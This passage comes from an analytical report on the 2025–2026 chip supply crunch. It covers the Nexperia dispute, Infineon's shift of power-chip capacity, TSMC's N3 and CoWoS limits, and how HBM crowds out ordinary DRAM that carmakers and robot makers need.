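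The surplus also reached Germany's Infineon, the largest maker of car chips. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, sales fell by 4% to €7.4 billion at its automotive division and by 16% at its industrial power division, according to Infineon's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). In October 2025, TechInsights' *Q2 2026 Automotive ASIC Undersupply Looms as 2025 Memory Utilization Reaches 95%* (2025) forecast no capacity limits for any kind of chip until the end of that year, but identified a risk that custom car chips would run short in 2026.

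Yet within weeks carmakers were again short of some of the simplest chips. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes diodes and transistors that cost a few cents and appear in almost every control unit in a car. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the chips that the company's European factories made.

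Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Other carmakers searched for substitutes, which they had to test before using them. China eased the ban in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order soon afterwards.

The two halves of the company are still in dispute. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Nexperia's own Chinese business and Zhang for what it estimates as $2 billion in damages, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia daagt Chinese eigenaar Wingtech voor rechter* (2026) lists the grounds as broken agreements and unfair competition. Later that month the Amsterdam court further limited Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, as Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reported. The court can fine Wingtech up to €300 million if it disobeys.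 Wingtech will appeal and says the order has no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Some car-plant stoppages have nothing to do with AI data centers. In late 2025, carmakers ran short of Nexperia's diodes even though factories had enough capacity to make them. This happened because the chips had to travel from a European fab to a Chinese packaging plant, and two governments were in a dispute over Nexperia, which owned both. A robot maker that used the same parts would have had the same problem.

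### Power chips for AI servers

Data centers do compete with cars and robots for power chips. A server rack receives electricity at a high voltage and lowers it to around one volt for the processor in several steps, each of which needs power chips. In May 2026 Infineon (2026) estimated that its customers need $100 to $250 worth of these chips for every kilowatt of AI computing, or about $175 on average. At that average, a data center that uses one gigawatt needs about $175 million worth.

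Many power chips are still made on 200 mm ("8-inch") wafers, the standard size before 300 mm. A 200 mm wafer has 44% of the area of a 300 mm one. TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) reported that TSMC began to wind down its 200 mm production in 2025 and plans to shut some of the fabs completely by 2027, and that Samsung was cutting even faster. TrendForce expected the world's 200 mm capacity to shrink by 2.4% in 2026, and foundries to use 85–90% of what remained, up from 75–80%. Zeng estimates that capacity will shrink by about 3%.

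The remaining foundries have moved capacity toward power chips, which earn them more. They took it from display-driver chips and image sensors, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). The most obvious losers so far are makers of screens and cameras, some of whom have turned to Chinese foundries. Motor drivers for cars and robots are also power chips, often made with similar processes, so the shift may add to the capacity that could make them. But they then have to compete with power chips for servers. Liu (2026), in *Power component prices keep rising as supply tightens*, reports from power-chip makers that high-margin AI products are crowding out others, and that customers now care more about securing deliveries than about price.

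Infineon has given the most detailed account of a supplier moving capacity from cars to AI. In May 2026 its chief executive, Jochen Hanebeck, told analysts that the company was switching wafer production from high-voltage parts for electric-car drivetrains to its data-center business, where demand "continues to strongly exceed supply". At first sight this fits the claim about allocation.

The details make it much weaker evidence. Hanebeck explained that too many suppliers had built factories for the drivetrain parts, that prices had fallen quickly and that electric cars were selling more slowly than predicted. The business was no longer profitable enough for Infineon and made up only about 7% of its automotive sales. He said the problem did not affect microcontrollers, analog chips, sensors or the company's other car transistors. Infineon was willing to sell capacity that its car customers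 did not want at a price it could accept. A shortage of drivetrain parts might still follow if electric-car sales recover after suppliers have converted their lines, but no carmaker had to build fewer cars in 2026 because of this decision.

Excluding drivetrain parts and a recently acquired networking business, and at constant exchange rates, Infineon expected its automotive sales to rise by almost 9% in the fiscal year, while global car production was expected to fall by about 2%. If Infineon were depriving carmakers of chips to supply data centers, its automotive sales would not be growing while car production fell.

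In both May and August 2026, Infineon described its AI power business as "in allocation" or "on allocation", the chip trade's term for rationing customers. Yet it expected idle factory lines to cost it around €650 million over the year. A chipmaker can have spare machines and a shortage at once because equipment for one process needs conversion before it can run another. The idle lines also show that AI demand had not yet used up the spare capacity left by the downturn.

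That slack may not last. In August 2026 Infineon reported that car customers were ordering more to rebuild their stocks, that delivery times were getting longer, and that customers were increasingly willing to pay extra for faster delivery. Several leading companies in AI data centers had signed, or were negotiating, agreements to reserve its capacity for several years, with some payment in advance. By November, orders and negotiations for data centers totaled more than €10 billion, according to trend's *Infineon mit Rekordquartal und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026). Infineon forecast that its sales of chips for data centers would grow from €2.2 billion in the fiscal year just ended to €4 billion in the next. It expected total sales to grow from €16.4 billion to about €20 billion, so data centers would account for about half the increase.

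Infineon is also adding capacity. In July 2026 it opened a factory in Dresden that makes power and analog chips on 300 mm wafers, and Hanebeck named AI power, cars and robotics as the markets it would help supply. A 300 mm wafer has more than twice the area of a 200 mm wafer, so companies that can move their chips to the larger size lose less capacity than the closure of 200 mm fabs suggests.

Hrishikesh S argued in October 2025 that packaging and assembly were the main bottleneck for power transistors. If so, a motor-chip maker could have all the wafers it needs and still deliver late because the packaging plant fills data-center orders first. Adding packaging capacity would be quicker than building a new fab, as the first section explained, but suppliers would have to be willing to invest in it.

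### Prices and waiting times in 2026

Buyers of older chips paid more throughout 2026. TrendForce reported in January that some foundries had announced increases of 5% to 20% for 200 mm wafers, this time for nearly all customers and processes. 丰宁 (2026), in *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨*, reports that several mature-node foundries raised prices by 10% to 45% over the year, and chip companies including STMicroelectronics, Infineon and NXP raised theirs by around 10% to 20%. Chen (2026), in *Beyond GPUs*, reports that Texas Instruments and China's Yangjie also raised prices. Wang (2026), in *DB HiTek gains pricing power as 8-inch supply tightens*, reported in September that the Korean foundry could also charge more as 200 mm supply tightened.

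AI is only one cause of the price increases. Chipmakers are also paying more for metals, energy and transport, and DIGITIMES's *China power semiconductor makers raise prices as AI and vehicle demand grows* (2026) mentions electric cars alongside AI servers as a source of demand in China. TrendForce found that PC makers were ordering power chips early because they feared that AI servers would take the capacity. Similar behavior contributed to the 2021 shortage.

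Chip shortages did not cause a wave of car-plant closures in the first half of 2026. Suppliers had raised prices once or twice and limited how much each customer could buy, but sources in the car supply chain described production as stable, according to Huang (2026), in *AI-driven chip price increases put automakers on alert as shortages stay limited*. S&P Global Mobility did not expect even the cost of memory chips, whose prices have risen most, to reduce car production, according to Automotive Logistics' *Auto sector at risk as chip suppliers favour AI data centres*.

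One reason is that the industry entered this shortage with more stock. Hrishikesh S notes that some carmakers began storing power transistors as early as 2024. Infineon's inventory at the end of June 2026 would have lasted 165 days. Many carmakers have also signed supply contracts since 2021 (see "Ways out of the shortage").

Smaller manufacturers have less protection. In October 2026, German companies were waiting more than 52 weeks for some parts and sometimes received incomplete orders, according to TweakPC's *Chipkrise trifft auch Deutschland mit voller Wucht*. Large industrial companies and carmakers had often secured their supply years ahead, but medium-sized firms usually could not. An independent robot maker is much closer to these firms than to Volkswagen. It buys motor drivers and microcontrollers in small numbers, perhaps through a distributor, and a year's wait for a single part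 could hold up a production run even if its main computer had arrived on time.

The pressure is likely to continue into 2027. In September the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026) reported in *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* that the Taiwanese foundry UMC expected to use more than 90% of its capacity that quarter and was preparing larger price rises for the following year. Powerchip, another foundry, reportedly wanted to raise prices by 40%. TSMC is also planning to reduce its mature-node production on 300 mm wafers over one to three years. TrendForce judged in May that these wafers were not yet severely short. But a customer forced to leave TSMC needs nearly a year to bring a newly designed chip into mass production elsewhere, so TrendForce expects the full effect only after the second half of 2027.

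## Advanced wafers and packaging

The chips whose shortage stopped car plants in 2021 came from older production lines, which makers of AI accelerators hardly use. For chips from the newest lines, designers of accelerators, driving computers and robots' on-board computers all depend on the same few factories, so the case that they compete for the same inputs should be strongest here. The busiest of these lines run TSMC's N3 family of processes, which most accelerator designers began using at almost the same time.

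### Why accelerators moved to N3 together

Phone makers usually adopt a new node first. Random defects ruin a smaller share of small dies than of large ones, so phone makers can accept a process that still produces many defects. Accelerator dies are about as large as a lithography machine can print, so their designers tend to wait until the process improves. N3 needed time to improve. Chiam and colleagues report that its first version had trouble with yield, the share of dies that work, and cost too much for what it offered. N3E, a simpler and cheaper variant, attracted more customers.

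Accelerator designers then moved to N3. Google had its seventh-generation TPU in production on N3 in 2025. Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin followed in 2026, and Meta moved its own chip in smaller numbers. AMD was already using N3, and will use it for some parts of its next accelerator and the newer N2 for others. Data centers also need other N3 chips, including Nvidia's Vera processor, the switches that connect accelerators to each other, and signal processors for optical cables.

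TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) explains that most high-end phone and PC processors were still on 3 nm when AI accelerators began using it. Few customers could switch manufacturers because Samsung and Intel trailed TSMC at 3 nm and designers settle most chip designs one to three years ahead.

TSMC had not built enough capacity for both groups. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. C.C. Wei told analysts in October 2026 that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for N3, and it plans a fab in Japan for 2028 in addition to the new ones in Taiwan and Arizona, as 张 reported.

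### How full the N3 lines are

Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027, counting host processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. They also expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026. A fab can exceed its planned capacity by running its machines harder, and TSMC was also moving some production steps to other fabs.

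Suppose TSMC makes 100 N3 wafers in 2026 and 125 in 2027. If AI's share reached 86% in 2027, its wafers would rise from about 60 to 107, and everyone else's would fall from about 40 to 18. Some of that fall would be voluntary because phone makers already planned to move to N2, though Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up the move.

These are one research firm's estimates, but later reports agree that N3 is in short supply. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, still too little to meet demand. It also reported that prices were expected to rise 15% in the second half of the year, which conflicts with Wei's promise that month to keep prices stable. In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that N2 was also in short supply, that Nvidia and Apple still took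 most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon had obtained more N3.

TSMC's own results also support this. The table compares the third quarter of 2026, from 张's transcript, with the same quarter a year earlier, from TSMC (2025) and Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion |
| N2, share of wafer revenue | None reported | 8% |
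| N3, share of wafer revenue | 23% | 33% |
| N5 family, share of wafer revenue | 37% | 28% |
| High-performance computing, share of revenue | 57% | 68% |
| Smartphones, share of revenue | 30% | 21% |
| Cars, share of revenue | 5% | 4% |

TSMC (2026) reported that N3's share had already reached 30% by the second quarter of 2026. Its N3 revenue roughly doubled over the year, though higher prices may account for part of that. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes accelerators and server processors, grew from about $19 billion to $32 billion, while car revenue went from about $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion. The published percentages are too coarse to show whether car revenue grew, but they do show that it didn't collapse.

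The results cannot confirm the 60% estimate, because TSMC reports revenue by node and by type of product but does not combine the two.

### Why phone makers have lost the most

TSMC's smartphone revenue stayed at just under $10 billion while its total revenue grew 41%. Phone makers as a group have so far missed out on growth rather than lost wafers they already had. The cuts at N3 are likely deeper, because some of the phone revenue now comes from N2.

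One reason is volume. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphone chips account for 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, more than a fifth of a year's output at the capacity TechNode reported. Robot makers have very few N3 wafers to give up.

Phone makers also want fewer wafers. Early in 2026 they had ordered enough chips for sales to grow slightly, but memory had become so expensive that Chiam and colleagues saw signs of sales falling by more than 10% instead. Wei said in October that higher component prices were still holding back consumer markets. The memory shortage therefore helps accelerator designers get logic wafers, because phone makers need fewer processors when they build fewer phones.

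Phone makers can also keep last year's processor in production for longer or move early to N2, where TSMC expects to more than double its yearly capacity in 2027. Carmakers have less freedom because they must repeat long safety tests when they change a chip.

### How many accelerators a phone maker's wafers could make

Chiam and colleagues estimated how many more Rubin accelerators could be made if TSMC moved some of the phone makers' 437,000 wafers to accelerators. Moving 5% of them (21,850 wafers) would yield about 0.1 million more accelerators, and moving 25% would yield about 0.7 million more.

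Rubin's size offers a check on these figures. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

*N* = π(*d*/2)²/*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*)

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 800 square millimeters, the formula gives 88.4 minus 23.6, or about 65 dies. Each Rubin needs two of them, so a perfect wafer would supply about 32 accelerators, and 21,850 wafers would supply about 700,000. That is seven times the estimate.

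Rounding may explain a little of the gap. The estimate for 25% of the wafers implies 6.4 Rubins per wafer. At that rate, 5% of the wafers would make 140,000 Rubins, which Chiam and colleagues may have rounded down to 0.1 million. The true gap would then be about fivefold.

Yield probably explains much of the rest. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is e^(−*DS*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a plausible value for a mature process, 45% of Rubin's dies would be free of defects, and a wafer would supply about 15 accelerators. At 0.2, 20% would be, and a wafer would supply 6.5, almost exactly the figure the estimate implies. But Nvidia can switch off a few faulty units and still sell the die, as chip designers commonly do, so the real yield should be higher than the yield from the formula.

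Supporting chips could explain the remainder, because the extra accelerators would need extra Vera processors and network chips, which also use N3 wafers. If defects reduced the supply to 15 Rubins per wafer, the supporting chips would have to take more than half of the reallocated wafers to lower the average to 6.4 per wafer. That seems high, since Nvidia's module has only one Vera for every two Rubins, so defects, supporting chips and packaging losses probably all contribute.

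If the lower figure is right, phone makers could do little to end the shortage. A quarter of their N3 wafers would make 0.7 million Rubins, about a third of the two million Nvidia chips that Amazon alone is due to install by mid-2028.

### Car and robot chips on the newest nodes

Few car chips use N3 so far. Chiam and colleagues mention that MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer best known for phone processors, has some car chips made on it, and TSMC's car-grade N3A should attract more. The designers of these chips buy from the same production lines as Nvidia and have the weakest claim to the small share that would be left in 2027.

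More of the relevant chips are made at 4 and 5 nm. In May 2026 the Chinese carmaker BYD announced its own 4 nm driving chip, the Xuanji A3, which runs the AI model in BYD's driver-assistance system, according to TechInsights' *Xuanji A3* (2026). Nvidia's Jetson Thor robot computer probably uses a 4 nm process as well. TSMC counts its 4 nm processes as part of its 5 nm family, which it also uses to make Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, according to heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

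Cars and robots might therefore gain from the move to N3, because TSMC should have room for driving and robot chips once Nvidia's accelerators leave the 4 nm lines. But that has not happened yet. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. TSMC's revenue from the 5 nm family seems to have grown slightly over the year, even though the family's share of total revenue fell.

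Wei said in October that TSMC was converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to support N3, and shifting capacity among N7, N5 and N3. This is the clearest way accelerators could take capacity from car and robot chips made on different processes. How much that matters depends on how many wafers robots will need, which is estimated in "How much chip supply robots need".

### Orders moving to Samsung and Intel

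Hsiao (2026), in *Chip supply chains shift*, named BYD, Google, AMD and Tesla as companies turning to Samsung because TSMC's advanced lines were fully booked. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), which relied on the same Nikkei Asia reporting, added Nvidia and said that some companies had placed orders while others were negotiating.

Tesla's order is the firmest of those that matter for cars and robots. Its contract with Samsung is worth $16.5 billion, and the push to make Tesla's chips led Samsung to start production early at its new fab in Taylor, Texas (Farooqui, 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*). Samsung makes one of these chips, a version of AI5 for Tesla's cars and its humanoid robot Optimus, on its 2 nm process, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Starts 2nm AI5 Chip Production for Tesla FSD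 and Optimus*. Samsung had finished preparing the design for the factory only about two months earlier, if the date in *Tesla AI5 chip reportedly completes tape-out for Samsung's Texas fab* (Wang, 2026) is right.

Price is another reason for these moves, alongside TSMC's shortage. Counterpoint Research expected TSMC to charge $30,000 or more for a 2 nm wafer and thought Samsung had won Tesla as a customer partly by offering a much lower price. A foundry short of big customers can afford to charge less because winning one also gives it experience.

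TrendForce (2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that Samsung was discussing 2 nm and 4 nm driving chips with BYD and others, while NIO, a smaller Chinese carmaker, already used Samsung's 5 nm process. Chinese carmakers need a foreign supplier for chips this advanced because China's largest foundry, SMIC, has only reached a 7 nm-class process. Just Auto notes that BYD, like nearly all carmakers, cannot make such chips itself. BYD might therefore have talked to Samsung even if TSMC had spare wafers.

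Intel's clearest gains have been in packaging. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon and Google have adopted its EMIB technology to some degree for Trainium and TPU chips, and that the US government favors companies that give Intel work.

Second suppliers weaken the claim that TSMC's choices decide which products arrive on time. A carmaker with enough money and a few years' notice can leave TSMC's queue, as Tesla has shown. But AI companies are going to Samsung too, so its queue may soon be long as well. An independent robot maker that buys finished modules has no chip design of its own to move, so it must wait for Nvidia or another module maker to switch manufacturers.

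### What CoWoS does and why robots do not need it

Accelerator designers need packaging as well as wafers. In CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), TSMC first places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the fine wiring between them. Tiny solder bumps connect the dies to this wiring, and vertical connections carry signals and power down through the interposer. TSMC then mounts the assembly on a substrate.

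The short, dense wiring lets memory send several terabytes of data a second to the processor. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article from the Chinese trade outlet 半导体行业观察, explains that CoWoS-L, the main version today, has small silicon bridges only where dies need dense links. A full silicon interposer costs more and warps more easily at large sizes. Nvidia uses another version for its Vera host processor, which therefore also takes up packaging capacity.

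A robot's on-board computer can do without HBM and advanced packaging. It runs one model for one machine, while a data center accelerator may serve many users at once from a much larger model. Jetson Thor uses LPDDR5X, which comes in separate conventional packages and does not need an interposer. LPDDR5X is slower than HBM, so a robot maker that wanted to run much larger models on board might one day need HBM and advanced packaging. For now, data centers use almost all CoWoS capacity, and a shortage of it does not directly delay robots.

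A CoWoS shortage could help phone makers and carmakers. If Nvidia cannot package more accelerators, it has no use for more N3 wafers, and TSMC can sell those wafers to them instead. When packaging becomes easier to get, accelerator designers can use every wafer TSMC will sell them.

### Whether wafers or packaging hold accelerators back

TSMC's CoWoS packaging was the main limit on accelerators in the early years of the AI boom. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that N3 wafers had become the main limit instead, and that packaging was "tight but easing". TSMC can add packaging lines faster than fabs, and it plans them to match its expected wafer output. It can also send work to ASE and to Amkor, which packaged some of Nvidia's H200 accelerators for China.

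Four months later, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had some reason to stress strong demand for TSMC. But others agreed that the shortage continued. In September, Chen listed CoWoS among the items in short supply. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported, citing TrendForce, that TSMC might raise the price of CoWoS by up to a fifth. TSMC had not confirmed this.

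Wafer and packaging capacity can both be full at once if TSMC builds just enough packaging for the wafers it expects to make. Packaging is faster to expand, though. The wait for packaging equipment is seven to nine months or more, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, while a new fab takes years. Wafers are therefore the stricter limit over a year or two, but a missing packaging machine can also delay accelerators over the next few months.

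Demand for packaging is still growing quickly. Morgan Stanley, quoted by 半导体行业观察, forecasts that large customers will need 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027. These wafers carry interposers and are separate from the N3 wafers that carry the logic. Nvidia's demand would rise from 780,000 to 1.2 million, and the other customers' combined demand would more than double. Packages are also getting bigger, so each wafer yields fewer of them. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large.

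The 2027 forecast works out to about 224,000 wafers a month, compared with the rumored TSMC output of 200,000 or more that Chen reported for that year. TrendForce expected TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity by over 60% by 2027 and the severe shortage to start easing slightly, with help from Amkor, ASE's subsidiary SPIL and Intel.

### Substrates, glass cloth, testers and old factories

Car and robot makers could still lose out to accelerator makers indirectly, because they compete for parts and services that all advanced chips need. The evidence is better for some of these than for others.

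Substrates are the part of packaging where data centers most plausibly compete with cars and robots. An on-board computer doesn't need an interposer, but its processor still sits on a substrate. Makers of large substrates reinforce them with cloth woven from T-glass, a glass that expands very little when heated and so keeps the package flat. TrendForce found that the CoWoS shortage had spread to substrates and packaging materials, and that Nvidia had secured large amounts of both substrates and T-glass in advance. Nvidia's agreement with Kinsus shows the same strategy. However, the company TrendForce describes as held back by late components is Google, which could not get everything it needed despite strong demand. A robot maker with far less money might do worse, although it also needs much smaller and simpler substrates, which may use other materials.

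The evidence on test machines is thinner. A large accelerator has far more circuits to test than a motor driver. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported in July that unmet AI demand was spreading to other foundries and to assembly and testing firms. That makes testing firms busier, but it does not show that test machines are in short supply or that carmakers' chips are waiting behind accelerators.

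Chen (2026), in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*, reports that packaging and testing firms and mature-node foundries have gained enough bargaining power to raise prices. Chen attributes the tight supply to AI demand and describes chip designers with orders they cannot fill. This is the most direct sign that a shortage at TSMC's newest fabs has reached the firms that also serve car and robot makers. But AI is only one cause of the price rises.

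Closing older lines could be another way that data centers take capacity from cars. Cleanroom space is scarce, and a foundry that shuts an old line could install packaging equipment in its place. Accelerators would then displace car chips even though the two are made on different equipment. TSMC has a clear incentive to do this, since it is cutting older production while expanding packaging. But the link between the closures and the new packaging lines is only an inference, and older fabs with low margins might have closed anyway. The documented conversion is from 5 nm to N3, which removes the kind of lines that make driving and robot computers.

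## High-bandwidth memory and the shortage of ordinary memory

Data centers, cars and robots compete more directly for memory than for any other kind of chip, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can move much of their capacity between HBM for accelerators, DDR5 for ordinary servers and LPDDR for cars.

### Why HBM takes so many wafers

Each memory cell in a DRAM chip stores one bit as an electric charge in a capacitor, and arrays of these cells fill most of the chip's area. An ordinary chip sends out its data through a few dozen connections at most. An HBM stack has 1,024 in HBM3E, the generation Blackwell uses, and 2,048 in HBM4. These connections run vertically through copper-filled holes in each die. The holes and the extra circuits that read so many cells at once take up area without storing data, so an HBM die is larger than an ordinary die with the same capacity.

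Stacking wastes more silicon because one bad bond usually ruins the whole stack, including dies that worked beforehand. The maker grinds the dies thin, bonds eight or twelve of them together in a stack and sets them on a base die that controls it. If each layer bonds correctly with probability *q*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *q*ⁿ. At 98% per layer, about 85% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 78% of twelve-layer ones. Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon are moving from eight layers to twelve in their accelerators.

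The two effects multiply. Let *a* be the area per bit of HBM and *y* the share of HBM that survives production, both relative to ordinary DRAM. Each usable bit of HBM needs *r* = *a*/*y* times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM. If HBM took up twice the area per bit and its surviving share were two thirds that of ordinary DRAM, *r* would be three.

Those inputs are only an illustration, but the industry reports a ratio of about three. Chiam and colleagues put it at roughly three, and S&P Global (2026) cites a Micron executive who put it above three and rising with each generation. Micron benefits when investors believe memory is hard to make, and analysts may partly rely on what the makers tell them, so the two figures may not be fully independent.

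Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E. HBM4 has twice as many connections as its predecessor, and they take up more area. Nvidia also wants each connection to carry about 11 gigabits a second, or about 2.8 terabytes a second per stack, and makers have struggled to produce enough dies that run at that speed. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues judged that Micron was behind its Korean rivals. By June Micron was reporting better HBM4 yields than it had expected, so fewer dies may be going to waste.

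### HBM's share of the world's DRAM capacity

Chiam and colleagues did not publish a total for DRAM production, but we can calculate total demand from their estimates of how much memory lower sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free. A 50% fall in shipments would free about 55,390 million gigabits, or 14% of all DRAM demand in 2026, so total demand must be about 396,000 million gigabits. A 25% fall would free about 27,690 million gigabits, nearly 80% of HBM demand, so HBM demand must be about 35,000 million gigabits. That would be enough for some 15 million accelerators with as much memory as Rubin.

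HBM thus accounts for about 9% of the bits. Its share of the wafers is

*w* = *rh*/(*rh* + 1 − *h*)

where *h* is its share of the bits and *r* is the wafer ratio. With a ratio of three, HBM takes about 23% of DRAM wafer capacity, and with a ratio of four it takes 28%. The sum assumes that makers meet all the demand, and rounding in the published percentages could move the result by about a point.

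The same estimates imply that consumer devices use about 111 billion gigabits. At a ratio of three, the wafers used for HBM could have produced 105 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. The HBM in accelerators alone therefore takes up almost as much DRAM capacity as all the world's phones, PCs and other consumer devices.

If memory makers switched those wafers to ordinary DRAM, they would have 29% more of it to sell, or 39% more at a ratio of four. The shortage is much smaller. In the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, 张 cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that DRAM supply would fall 4.9% short of demand in 2026, the widest gap since 2011. HBM more than accounts for the shortage, although memory makers would have built less capacity without it.

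Cars need little of this memory. If each of the roughly 80 million cars built in a year had 16 gigabytes of DRAM, which is probably too high for the average car, they would need about 10 billion gigabits, less than 3% of total demand. Memory makers could supply every carmaker in full with little effect on their other customers, much as TSMC could have done in 2021.

### Servers also buy the memory that cars use

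AI data centers need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, because their host processors use it. Nvidia's Vera processor has three times as much ordinary DRAM as its predecessor, Grace, according to Chiam and colleagues. Vera uses LPDDR5X, as do Jetson Thor and the newest driving computers, so data centers and cars are buying nearly the same chip, apart from the extra testing for car-grade parts.

Each Vera shares a module with two Rubins, which have 576 gigabytes of HBM4 between them. If a gigabyte of HBM4 takes four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, the HBM4 takes as much as 2,304 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and Vera's 1,536 gigabytes account for 40% of the module's DRAM wafers. The module's memory takes as much wafer capacity as that of 60 Turing driving chips from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, if each has the 64 gigabytes of LPDDR5X listed in Counterpoint Research's *Memory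 Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026).

AI also increases demand for servers without accelerators. Preparing data, coordinating AI agents and training models by trial and error all keep general-purpose processors busy, according to Chiam and colleagues. Cloud companies are also replacing many old servers, which they would have had to do even without AI.

A slump in phone and PC sales will not free much memory for carmakers. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15% in 2026, but a 10% fall would reduce DRAM demand by only about 3%. They believed Samsung had already planned for a decline of that size, and that server demand would more than make up for it over the next two years.

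### Why ordinary DRAM became as profitable as HBM

By March 2026 HBM no longer had higher profit margins than ordinary DRAM, because customers agree on HBM prices well in advance, while contract prices for ordinary DRAM change much more often. Micron had settled the price and volume of all its HBM for 2026 by December 2025, according to StatementDog's transcript of its results call, *美光科技 (MU) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 58 to 63% in the second quarter of 2026, 张 reports.

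Suppose ordinary DRAM sells for $5 a gigabyte. With a wafer ratio of three, HBM has to sell for $15 a gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer, ignoring the cost of stacking. A maker that has agreed to sell HBM at $18 is better off making HBM. If ordinary DRAM then rises by 60% to $8, HBM would have to sell for $24 to match it, but the maker has already agreed to $18.

Memory makers still have to deliver the HBM they have sold, but they have less reason to convert more wafers to it. This helps buyers of ordinary memory only until the next round of contracts, which covers 2027. Chiam and colleagues warn that ordinary DRAM will become even scarcer if higher prices then lead memory makers to move more wafers to HBM.

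Carmakers must also compete with data centers for ordinary DRAM, and they have been less profitable customers. In the quarter that ended in November 2025, Micron's gross margin was 66% in the unit that serves large cloud companies, 54% in phones and PCs, 51% in its other data-center business and 45% in the unit that serves carmakers. Prices then rose so quickly that Micron forecast a company-wide margin of 81% two quarters later. In June 2026 it reported that sales had grown by 346% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meet Micron, the under-the-radar chipmaker that just reported a 346% sales surge*).

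Bouchaud and S (2025), analysts at S&P Global Mobility, argued in December 2025 that this would make memory expensive for carmakers rather than unavailable. They said carmakers would get the volume they needed in 2026 and 2027 if they paid as much per wafer as other industries. Wu Yongqiao, a Bosch executive in China, later described a similar market, saying that suppliers of car memory charged the same prices worldwide and that "no one can negotiate" (Yicai Global, *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*).

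But memory makers are also rationing quantities. In November 2026 Yicai Global cited TrendForce data showing that the three big makers had already allocated most of their 2027 capacity. Cloud and AI companies had secured most of it through long-term contracts, and other customers were getting only 60 to 70% of what they had requested. Customers who expect to be cut back ask for more than they need, so the true shortfall is probably smaller than 30 to 40%.

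Data centers are paying more too. In August 2026 the companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips told large customers that many prices would rise by more than 15% for systems shipped from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). The increase was due to the cost of memory, which even Nvidia was unwilling or unable to absorb. Cloud companies that cannot get enough accelerators will probably accept it, but carmakers have a harder time passing on their costs, especially in China.

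### What expensive memory costs carmakers

Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, and at Level 4 it drives itself under set conditions without needing anyone to take over. Cars need more memory as they do more. A high-end infotainment system has 4 to 24 gigabytes, and adding self-driving features can bring the total to 70, according to ANI (2026), *Memory Chip Giants Battle for Dominance in Automotive Sector*. 张 gives at least 300 gigabytes for Level 4, and up to 256 for an AI assistant in the car.

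Averages are harder to compare because some count flash storage as well as DRAM. Counting both, Micron says the average car had 90 gigabytes in 2023 and 278 in 2026.

The extra cost follows the same pattern. Wu told an industry forum in November that higher DDR prices had raised the Bosch group's costs by about €2 billion. Yicai Global reports Bosch's estimates of how much memory, circuit boards and capacitors (a common electronic part) will add to the cost of making each car in 2027.

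| Type of car | Extra cost per car in 2027 |
|---|---|
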